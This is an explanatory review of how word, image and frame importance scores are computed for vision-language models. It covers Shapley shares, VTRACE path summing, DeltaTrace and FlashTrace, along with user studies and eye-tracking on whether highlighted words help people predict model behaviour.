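Low scores for images and frames are much weaker evidence, because Shapley values can give almost all the credit to text even when the model can't answer without the video. Suppose the output is 1 if a certain word and at least one of n interchangeable frames are present, and 0 otherwise. If the word and frames are added in random order, adding the word changes the output from 0 to 1 unless it comes before every frame, so its Shapley value is n/(n + 1). With one frame, the word and the frame get half the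 credit each. With 64 frames, the word gets 98.5% and all the frames together get 1.5%, yet removing the video would reduce the output to 0.

Real videos are less repetitive than this, and the six models don't follow the pattern closely. VideoLLaMA3 receives the most frames, but its video has the highest Modality Contribution on EgoSchema. Still, some of the credit given to text probably arises because neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, while few words in a question have a substitute.

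The multiple-choice format also favours text, because the options are text and the model must use them to answer. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Parcalabescu and Frank found text shares of 85% to 97% on VQA questions without options.

The way researchers remove inputs may add to the imbalance. Shapley values depend largely on combinations in which many inputs are missing. Half the frames of a video usually still show what happened, but half the words of a question may make no sense, so deleting text can disrupt the model more. Nguyen suggests that the image also gets too little credit because the blacked-out squares don't line up with the patches the model uses, so some of the hidden information may survive.

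Pollard and Wray also asked Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to rank the frames by their importance for each question. Its rankings barely correlated with the Shapley rankings, and they take this as a sign that the models often focus on irrelevant frames. But Gemini's choices only show which frames seem relevant, which may not be the ones another model used, and near-identical frames have no meaningful order. A more worrying example is a question whose answer was the jack of spades. VideoLLaMA3 had received a frame showing the card, but that frame's score was close to zero.

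On their project page, Pollard and Wray accept that the models need the video to perform at their best and that text is more information-dense. It is therefore hard to call the text share "too much" based on its size alone. The newest model in these comparisons dates from 2025, so the shares may differ in current systems.

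## How are words scored when a model reasons before it answers?

A current vision-language model may write several sentences about a picture before it answers the question "what color is the ball" with "red". To score the question's words, a researcher must first choose whether to explain the probability of the final "red", of the tokens in the closing sentence, or of the tokens in the whole reply.

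### Which output to explain

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, write the choice as a formula:

F = Σ over t in T of log p(yₜ | x, y before t)

Here x is the prompt, y is a stored reply and T is the set of positions to explain. To test a question word, they mask it and run the model again on the same stored reply. The model assigns new probabilities to the stored tokens instead of writing a new reply. If T covers the whole reply, F is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reply.

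Long replies make this probability hard to interpret. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, give the example of a 125-token reply, the average length in their tests on charts. If masking something lowers the probability of each token by 5%, the probability of the whole reply falls by 99.84%. They therefore take the 125th root of the reply's probability, which reduces the drop to 5%.

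The root causes the opposite problem for a word that affects only the answer, because it understates that word's effect. If masking the word cuts the probability of the final "red" to a hundredth of its original value and leaves the probabilities of the other 124 tokens unchanged, the normalised probability falls by only 3.6%. A word that slightly alters the style of every sentence can therefore score higher than one that decides the answer.

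Replies also tend to repeat the question. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence*, the model begins by restating that it has to find the perimeter of the parallelogram. Masking "parallelogram" in the question would make that sentence less likely even if the model didn't need the word to work out the answer. Explaining only the answer avoids this problem, but it can miss most of the question's influence.

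### Credit that stops at the reasoning

Suppose the model first writes "The ball is red" and then gives its answer, with these invented probabilities:

| | With "ball" in the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "The ball is red" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Then answering "red" | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If we explain only the answer, "ball" scores 0.01, because the model can copy the colour from its own sentence. If we explain the whole reply, removing "ball" lowers its probability from 0.49 to about 0.05. We can't tell from either number whether the model would still answer "red" without the word, since it might write "The toy is red" instead. To find out, a researcher would have to remove "ball", let the model write many new replies, and count the answers.

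Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much credit stops at the reasoning in a text-only model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to find several pieces of information scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. The researchers scored the context with AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards from the answer through the network. The share of credit that went to the model's own tokens rose from about 80% without reasoning to over 90% with it.

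They also checked what share of the input tokens known to matter were among the highest-scoring 10% of input tokens. The share was 26% when the model answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would find about 10%, so when the model reasoned first, the scores were no better than chance at finding the tokens known to matter.

A low direct score can still be accurate. Saporita and colleagues gave three vision-language models a complete chain of reasoning about a chart and blocked the text tokens from reading the image. The blocking affected the final answer much less than the reasoning, and it had very little effect on the answer in Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. These two models take the final answer mostly from the text they have just written. A direct score describes that last step correctly but leaves out where the text came from.

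### Pairwise scores in VTRACE

*Tracing the Evidence*, from September 2026, proposes VTRACE, a method that follows credit through the model's reasoning. It first scores every pair of tokens by how much the earlier one contributes to the later one.

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, every earlier token i offers a vector fᵢ, and the later token j adds these vectors together, each multiplied by an attention weight αⱼᵢ. Let Δⱼ be the resulting change to token j. The pairwise score is

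W_ij = average over layers of [ Σ over heads of αⱼᵢ ⟨fᵢ − f̄, Δⱼ⟩ ]₊ / ‖Δⱼ‖

The heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, each with its own weights and vectors. The angle brackets denote a measure of how closely two vectors align, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to zero. The vector f̄ is the average over all input tokens of the same kind, so VTRACE compares patches with the average patch and prompt words with the average prompt word.

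In this invented example, three patches each have an attention weight of 1, and the change to the later token is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Patch | Vector | Score without subtracting the average | Score in VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| B | (5, 0) | 4.0 | 0 |
| C | (5, −1) | 3.4 | 0 |

The patches look much alike before the subtraction because they share the 5. Subtracting the average leaves only what sets each patch apart. But if the 5 represented "snow" and the question was about the weather, no patch would get credit for the information the answer depends on.

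VTRACE doesn't keep negative values, so a word that counts against the answer can look the same as a word without influence. Patch C, for example, would otherwise score −0.6. The pairwise scores also don't use the output probabilities, so, like Kim and Zhang's 2017 scores, they can be high for a word that doesn't affect the answer.

### Summing all the paths

The second step adds up every route from one token to another. Let token 1 be the question word "ball", token 2 a word of the reasoning and token 3 the answer. VTRACE first divides all pairwise scores by the largest one. Suppose this gives

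| From | To the reasoning word | To the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning word | | 1.0 |

The direct route from "ball" to the answer has a score of 0.1. The route through the reasoning has a score of 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, so the total for "ball" is 0.9.

With hundreds of tokens there are far too many routes to list, but a matrix calculation gives the same total. Multiplying W by itself gives the sum over all two-step routes, multiplying again gives the three-step routes, and so on. A token can only affect later tokens, so the series ends, and its sum is

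R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The number γ sets the weight of longer routes, and VTRACE uses 1. For the three tokens,

| I − W | | | | (I − W)⁻¹ | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | | 1 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top right entry is the 0.9 found by hand. With γ = 0.5, it would be 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

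In one of the paper's examples, the answer depends on a police officer's cap. Direct scores rank the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following only the strongest route raises it to 51st. Summing all routes raises it to 2nd, because the information reaches the answer through several words, such as "wearing" and "badge".

The sum also favours early tokens, whatever they contain. Suppose every token has a direct score of 0.01 for every later token. With m tokens between two others, the sum over all routes is 0.01 × 1.01ᵐ, which is 0.027 for m = 100 and about 210 for m = 1,000. The earliest tokens get by far the highest scores, even though all the direct scores are equal. In VTRACE, 42% of a generated token's credit comes from more than 20 positions back before the summation, and 75% after it. Real scores are much less even than in the example, but position alone probably still explains some of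 that increase. The question and the image come first in the prompt, so a position effect would look like success at tracing credit to its source.

VTRACE then gives each token the score

u = (1 + incoming) × outgoing

where "outgoing" is the total from the token to the output being explained and "incoming" is the total it receives from earlier tokens. If two question words both have an outgoing total of 0.9, but the first receives nothing and the second receives 2, they score 0.9 and 2.7. This makes some sense, since masking the second word also blocks whatever passes through it. But the same route now counts towards several tokens, so the scores don't add up to a change in the output as IG scores do.

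### Rescaling the image scores

The last step makes image and text scores comparable. VTRACE masks the image, then the prompt text, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the reply falls each time. It divides the joint effect with a Shapley calculation for two inputs:

φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

Suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 4 for the text and 7 for both. The image gets ½ (2 + 7 − 4) = 2.5 and the text gets 4.5. If the patch scores add up to 10 and the word scores to 90, VTRACE multiplies every patch score by 5. The patch scores then add up to 50, and 50 to 90 is the required ratio of 2.5 to 4.5. If any of the quantities involved is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores as they are.

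All patch scores change by the same factor and word scores don't change, so the first two steps determine how the question words rank in importance.

### Other ways to follow the credit

FlashTrace, proposed by Pan and colleagues, also follows credit through the reasoning, but in rounds. The first round scores everything before the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by its score from the first round, and the method then adds up the input scores from all rounds. For the three-token table, two rounds would give "ball" 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, the same as VTRACE. The results differ when the reasoning forms a chain, because each further link needs another round. FlashTrace saves time by adding up the vectors of all the target tokens first and explaining them together instead of one by one.

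FlashTrace and VTRACE work from attention weights and the vectors that attention moves, without using gradients. AttnLRP makes a backward pass through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but replaces some of the rules so that each layer passes on all the credit it receives. It needs one pass for every token it explains. *GLIMPSE* (2025) multiplies attention weights by ordinary gradients and combines the results over layers and generated tokens to explain a whole free-form reply.

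DeltaTrace compares two complete runs of the model, one with the real words and one with each word replaced by an end-of-text marker. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, whereas a gradient uses the slope at one point. In the earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂), either word is enough to bring the output to 1. Between the two runs, the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2 and each word scores 1/2. The gradient gives both words zero. DeltaTrace's scores keep their signs and add up exactly to the change in F.

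But DeltaTrace scores can depend on how the network is built, as guided backpropagation scores do. When two changing inputs are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For example, when both inputs of x₁x₂² go from 0 to 1, a network that squares x₂ first gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1/2 each. A network that computes the same function by multiplying x₁ by x₂, and then by x₂ again, gives x₁ a score of 1/4 and x₂ a score of 3/4.

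### Results on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

*Tracing the Evidence* compares VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six visual reasoning benchmarks: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. The model writes one reply of up to 2,048 tokens to each question, and every method explains that reply. Insertion and deletion tests then restore or remove the input in up to 20 groups. Removing input means blurring parts of the image and replacing question tokens with padding. After each step, the researchers measure the length-normalised probability of the stored reply.

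Besides FlashTrace and AttnLRP, the comparison includes IFR and FlowTracer (from *How Does Reasoning Flow?*), which also follow information through the network's internal connections. It also includes Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers; *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, which adds second derivatives to gradients; and ReAGent, which replaces words and measures the effect. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, with words and patches ranked together.

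| Method | Uses gradients? | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | No | 0.614 | 0.182 |
| FlashTrace | No | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| AttnLRP | Modified backward pass | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| IFR | No | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention Rollout | No | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| FlowTracer | No | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| HETA | Yes | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| ReAGent | No | 0.375 | 0.331 |

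The paper reports gains of 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion over the best competing method on each benchmark. Both gains are about 0.04 in absolute terms. The deletion percentage is larger because the competing scores are lower for deletion than for insertion.

VTRACE also leads in most of the tests on Qwen3-VL-4B and two sizes of InternVL3.5, which cover three of the benchmarks. The few exceptions include joint insertion on MMStar with InternVL3.5-2B, where HETA beats VTRACE by 0.714 to 0.707. VTRACE did about as well on replies with wrong answers as on those with right ones, which matters to anyone using the scores to look for the cause of an error.

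Part of the advantage comes from a similarity between the method and the test. To rescale the image scores, VTRACE measures how much masking the image or the text lowers the probability of the stored reply. The tests measure almost the same thing in smaller steps. The paper's ablation, which removes one component at a time, gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Version of VTRACE | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
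|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without summing paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Rescaling accounts for 0.008 of the insertion result and 0.013 of the deletion result, or very roughly a fifth and a third of the lead over the other methods. Summing the paths contributes far more. It also helped when the researchers ranked question words and patches separately, and that test is the most relevant evidence for word scores. But none of the seven competing methods ranks tokens simply by position, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from favouring early tokens.

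The tests also cover the whole reply, so a ranking can do well by finding the question words that the model repeats, even if it misses those that decide the answer. The tests would be closer to what most users want to know if they measured only the final answer and let the model write new reasoning after each deletion.

The table isn't a fair test of gradients either. The methods differ in many ways besides whether they use gradients, and the table leaves out IG, which most of the older work on question words used. Pan and colleagues report that IG can take more than ten hours to explain one reply of 5,000 tokens. The table also leaves out GLIMPSE, so its results can't be compared with those of the other methods.

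The ranking of methods can depend on the test. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on text-only tasks with Qwen3-8B. On 48 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP was best at finding the sentences that people had marked as necessary. It found all of them for 87.5% of the questions, against 85.4% for DeltaTrace and 75% for FlashTrace. In the deletion test on the same questions, where lower scores are better, AttnLRP came last of the seven with 0.155, against 0.028 for DeltaTrace and 0.033 for FlashTrace. AttnLRP could do well on the first test and poorly on the second because the sentences a person would need may differ from the tokens the model needs to reproduce its reply.

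*Tracing the Evidence* also tests the scores as a training signal. Giving the highest-scoring 40% of a reply's tokens 1.5 times the usual weight during reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.99 to 65.27. The comparison has no run that gave the extra weight to a random 40% of tokens, so the improvement is weak evidence that the scores identified the right ones.

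### Removing the influence of earlier words

Other methods are used to find the part of the image that led the model to write each word. Earlier words can distort the result. When a model has written "a man holding a red" and adds "ball", the resulting image map for "ball" may also highlight regions that belong to "man" or even to a comma.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, try to subtract this interference. They convert each image token's internal state directly into scores for the words of the vocabulary and read off the score for "ball", which requires no gradients. They do this for several resized or shifted versions of the image and average the maps. Then they average the maps of all the earlier words into a context map C and subtract as much of it as fits the map A of the current word:

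A − βC, with β = ⟨A, C⟩ / ⟨C, C⟩

If A is (4, 3) for two regions and C is (2, 0), β is 2 and the result is (0, 3). The first region drops out because it was just as prominent for the earlier words. Removing it would be a mistake if the ball were in that region. "Red" and "ball" describe the same object, so their maps should overlap. To limit such errors, the method gives less weight to earlier words at which the model was predicting similar next words.

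On Qwen2-VL-2B, the method scored 44.45 for overlap with the right objects on one set of captions, compared with 39.10 for an earlier method called TAM. On another set, it scored 37.20, compared with 30.83 for TAM. These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

The earlier words include those of the question, so the method treats their influence as interference, whereas VTRACE tries to trace it. The method can't score question words. Instead, it estimates where in the picture a generated word came from.

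### Which generated words depend on the image?

Saporita and colleagues measured how much each word that a model writes depends on the image. They stopped the text tokens from attending to the image in nine neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how far the probability of each generated word fell. The study, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, covers captions for photographs and step-by-step reasoning about charts, using only outputs that were correct. These are some of the words with the largest and smallest drops:

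| Model | Charts, large drop | Charts, small drop | Captions, large drop | Captions, small drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | "first" (66%) | "a" (3%) | "near" (55%) | "food" (1%) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | "examine" (77%) | "the" (7%) | "situated" (64%) | "image" (0.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | "examine" (62%) | "of" (4%) | "next" (53%) | "image" (0.6%) |

They conclude that words for spatial, temporal and procedural relations depend strongly on the image, while articles, pronouns and prepositions such as "of" come mostly from the surrounding text. This is convincing for "near" and "situated", which describe what a photograph shows, but less so for "examine", which would suit almost any chart. The model may need to detect a chart before it writes "examine", without using the chart's contents. Replacing the image with a different chart, instead of blocking it, would test whether the word depends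 on those contents or only on the presence of a chart.

The figure for "food" is low for the same reason that the direct score for "ball" is low. LLaVA usually writes "food" in phrases like "a plate of food", where the preceding words are enough to predict it. The image may have influenced "food" through "plate", but the measurement doesn't capture this influence because it keeps the earlier words fixed.

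The lists also include only words above the 90th percentile in frequency. Most names of objects and colours are too rare to qualify individually, so the results don't show that "near" depends on the image more than "zebra" does.

These figures measure how the image affects the words a model writes, whereas the older studies measured how the words of a question affect the answer. Small drops for "a" and "of" therefore don't conflict with the high scores that content-free question words received in 2018 and 2020. A model may not need the image to write "many" after "how", but may still give a completely different answer when a user's question contains "many".

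## Do highlighted words help people understand the model?

People usually see word scores as colours on the words of the question. To test whether the colours help, researchers can ask people to predict what the model will do, with and without the colours. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation is convincing, because researchers can check the predictions against what the model does.

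### Predicting a model's answers

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues ran this test with 280 paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, 2018). The model was a classifier with 1,000 possible answers that gives attention weights to both question words and image regions. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. Workers practiced on the first 50 images, some with feedback on what the model had done, and were tested on the last 50.

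| Task | Simple guess | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.3% (always "yes") | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| What will it answer? | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Workers learned a lot about the model from fifty examples with feedback. For instance, they learned that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. They also predicted the model's exact answers almost 20 points better than they would have by simply guessing its most common answer.

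The researchers then added explanations. Some workers saw a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, but not the answers. Others saw attention weights over the image and the question words, or a map from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight image regions. None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference to how well workers did on either task, with or without feedback.

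This study gives only indirect evidence about word scores. The workers saw the word weights together with an image map, and the weights came from the model's attention, not from an attribution method. Each worker saw only one question, so none could compare how the model treated the words of different questions. The study could also have missed a small benefit, because its 280 workers were spread over two tasks, seven questions and several kinds of help. Still, its results make a benefit as large as that of feedback unlikely.

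The image maps did contain some information about failures. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy from features of the question and the image, and with 73% accuracy when Grad-CAM maps replaced the image features. But the network learned from thousands of examples, while the workers had 50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

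### Anticipating failures

Two studies from 2020 had results more favourable to explanations, though neither used scores for question words. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people predicted, before seeing a VQA system's answer, whether it would be right. A control group of 15 saw no explanations. Five other groups of 15 saw attention maps, highlighted objects, written descriptions or combinations of these. The groups with explanations predicted more accurately, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions the system got wrong (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.061 for those it got right).

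Some of that improvement could come from people becoming more willing to predict failure, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the test assumes independent trials and each person contributed more than a hundred on average. When the system was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions.

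*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handles them. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities for 100 questions, and half the participants also saw image attention maps. The maps raised the final correlation between people's rankings and the true ranking from 0.76 to 0.81 for an older model, and from 0.61 to 0.92 for a newer one based on BERT.

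Each group in the second result had only ten people, and the group without maps did unusually badly, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The newer model's accuracy was 88.4% on questions about actions and 86.6% on questions about attributes such as colour, a gap too small for people to detect reliably from 25 examples of each. Yet ranking these two types in the wrong order is enough to lower a perfect rank correlation from 1 to 0.8.

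Attention maps can also mislead people. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, observed that a map often highlights the relevant part of the image even when the model's answer is wrong, which leads people to expect a correct answer. They added "error maps" that mark regions where the model tends to fail, and these helped people judge whether an answer was correct. Word scores can mislead in the same way, since the word "many" can have a high score even when the model miscounts.

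Written explanations have a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) secretly gave VQA systems greyscale versions of some pictures, while 160 participants saw every picture in colour. Half the participants saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw written explanations. One system explained its answer about the season by saying that the trees were green, although it had received no colour. The explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not the systems had received colour. The researchers had hoped that the explanations would help people notice the defect.

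This study measured people's impressions of the systems, not their predictions. Sieker and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues that did use highlighted words, in text classification and question answering. The highlights made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

### How people read a highlighted word

Highlights may fail to help partly because people misread them. To test this, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people sentences with words shaded in red, darker for higher importance scores. After each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of its words had been to the model. Since the colour already showed the importance, nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

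They ran three studies. In the first, 50 workers each rated a word in each of 150 short English sentences from reviews, supposedly scored by a model that judges whether a review is positive. The second repeated this with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. Both used random scores, so the colours were unrelated to the words' meaning or length. The third used real integrated gradients scores for a review classifier, with 60 people. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

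| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the score within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
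| Word position | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

The score had by far the largest effect in the first study, so people did use the colours. But word length also affected ratings in all three studies. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured boxes around longer words, but have no firm explanation for the fall.

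The effects of frequency and position are less certain, because each appeared in only one study. With 26 tests of factors other than the score, about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. But the third study collected only 3,000 ratings for ordinary colouring, compared with 7,500 in the first, so it may have missed effects that the first could detect.

People also let their own opinions influence their reading. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning received higher ratings than their colours justified, as if people were partly rating what would matter to them. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, ["even though the AI coded it as red color"](), 

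because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

These habits could distort how people read a highlighted question even when its scores are correct. Suppose "is" and "umbrella" have equal scores in "what color is the umbrella". They get the same shade of red, but "umbrella" has four times the coloured area, so a reader may think it mattered more. Many of the high-scoring words in the VQA studies of 2018 and 2020, such as "is", "how" and "many", are short. They also seem unimportant to most readers, who may discount them for both reasons. In the question about the white bricks, a reader who expects "symmetrical" to matter may give it more weight than its pale colour indicates. So a faithful highlight could leave people with a more plausible but less accurate idea of the model.

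Comparisons between questions are also risky. People gave the same shade a lower rating in a longer sentence, perhaps because they had more colours to compare it with. Their ratings also rose as they saw more sentences, and in English this continued through all 150. Someone who looks at five highlighted questions may therefore read the colours differently from someone who looks at a hundred. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that the surrounding words also affect how people read the colours.

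None of these experiments used questions about images. The English sentences were about as short as VQA questions, so the effect of word length probably applies to them too. But the participants were not specialists, and developers who work with such displays every day might read them more accurately.

### Correcting the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary colouring and 50 with each remedy.

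The first remedy changes the colours to cancel the expected error. A statistical model fitted to the first study's ratings predicts how important each word will seem, given its colour, its length and the other factors. A program then adjusts the colours in small, repeated steps, lightening the words that people would overrate and darkening those they would underrate. For the sentence "I remain unhappy", the procedure removed 84% of the predicted error.

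The colour correction worked less well with real readers. It removed the drift in ratings during the experiment, but that drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colouring in this study. For word length, it replaced one distortion with a different one of about the same size. By design, the correction can also give two words with equal scores different shades, which would mislead a reader who compares the colours carefully.

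The second remedy replaces the colours with a bar chart, where every word has a column of the same width and the height of its bar shows its score. This eliminated the effect of word length. People gave somewhat lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose with the score much as they did with colours. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies, including the effect of a score's rank within the sentence. Still, bars are easy to draw, and these results favour them over coloured text for showing the scores of the words in a question.

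### Where people look in a question

Another way to compare models with people is to record where people look while they read. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read questions from the second VQA dataset and then looked at the images. The recordings cover 3,990 question-image pairs, each viewed by three people. The researchers correlated the time spent on each word with the attention weights of five VQA classifiers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the words fell in the same order on both measures.

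| Model | Accuracy | Correlation with gaze on the question |
|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid features | 70.2% | −0.06 |
| MCAN, region features | 67.2% | −0.04 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.25 |
| BAN | 65.9% | −0.13 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.23 |

The two most accurate models show almost no agreement with people. This may be partly because MCAN mixes information between words in several layers, and the researchers took its weights after this mixing. By then, the weight at the position of "umbrella" may largely reflect information from other words.

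Within each of the five models, however, answers were more likely to be correct when the word weights resembled human gaze. Sood and colleagues conclude that making models attend to text more like people would improve them. But they didn't adjust for question type or length, so simple questions could explain the pattern. For example, people and models may both attend mostly to "sport" in "what sport is this", and the models may be right because the question is easy.

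The same group tested the idea directly in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2023). They built predictions of human attention into an MCAN model during training but did not make a new comparison with recorded gaze.

| Human-like attention added to | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.65% |
| Image only | 73.67% |
| Question only | 73.77% |
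| Both | 73.98% |

The gain from the question alone is 0.12 points, and it was only 0.03 on the validation data. The result for both also depends on where the predictions enter the network, since six other arrangements scored between 71.55% and 73.73%. So human-like attention to words seems to help little, at least when added this way. This test is not decisive, because the model keeps adjusting its other weights and may learn to work around the addition.

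Even strong agreement with human gaze would show only that word scores are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. A program that coloured each question according to average human gaze, without using the model, would match people almost perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. Gaze is also an imperfect record of which words people rely on, since readers often skip short, familiar words that they still understand.

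### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A non-exhaustive search found no user studies from 2025 or 2026 that test scores for question words in vision-language models. The recent work it found concerns written explanations, which these models can produce on request. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people and language models acting as judges can better predict a language model's behaviour after reading its explanation of itself.

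For vision-language models, *Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses an automatic measure as one of its comparisons. A program hides every mention of the answer in a written explanation, and a second model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports that answer. This measures whether the explanation justifies the answer, not whether a person could use it to predict the model's next answer.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are difficult to scale up, which makes it attractive to replace them with language models. According to the paper's subtitle, however, such simulators can bypass the explanations. In VQA, a simulator that can see the picture might predict "red" because it would give that answer itself, without using the highlighted words. It also might not share the human tendency to overrate a word with a larger coloured box.
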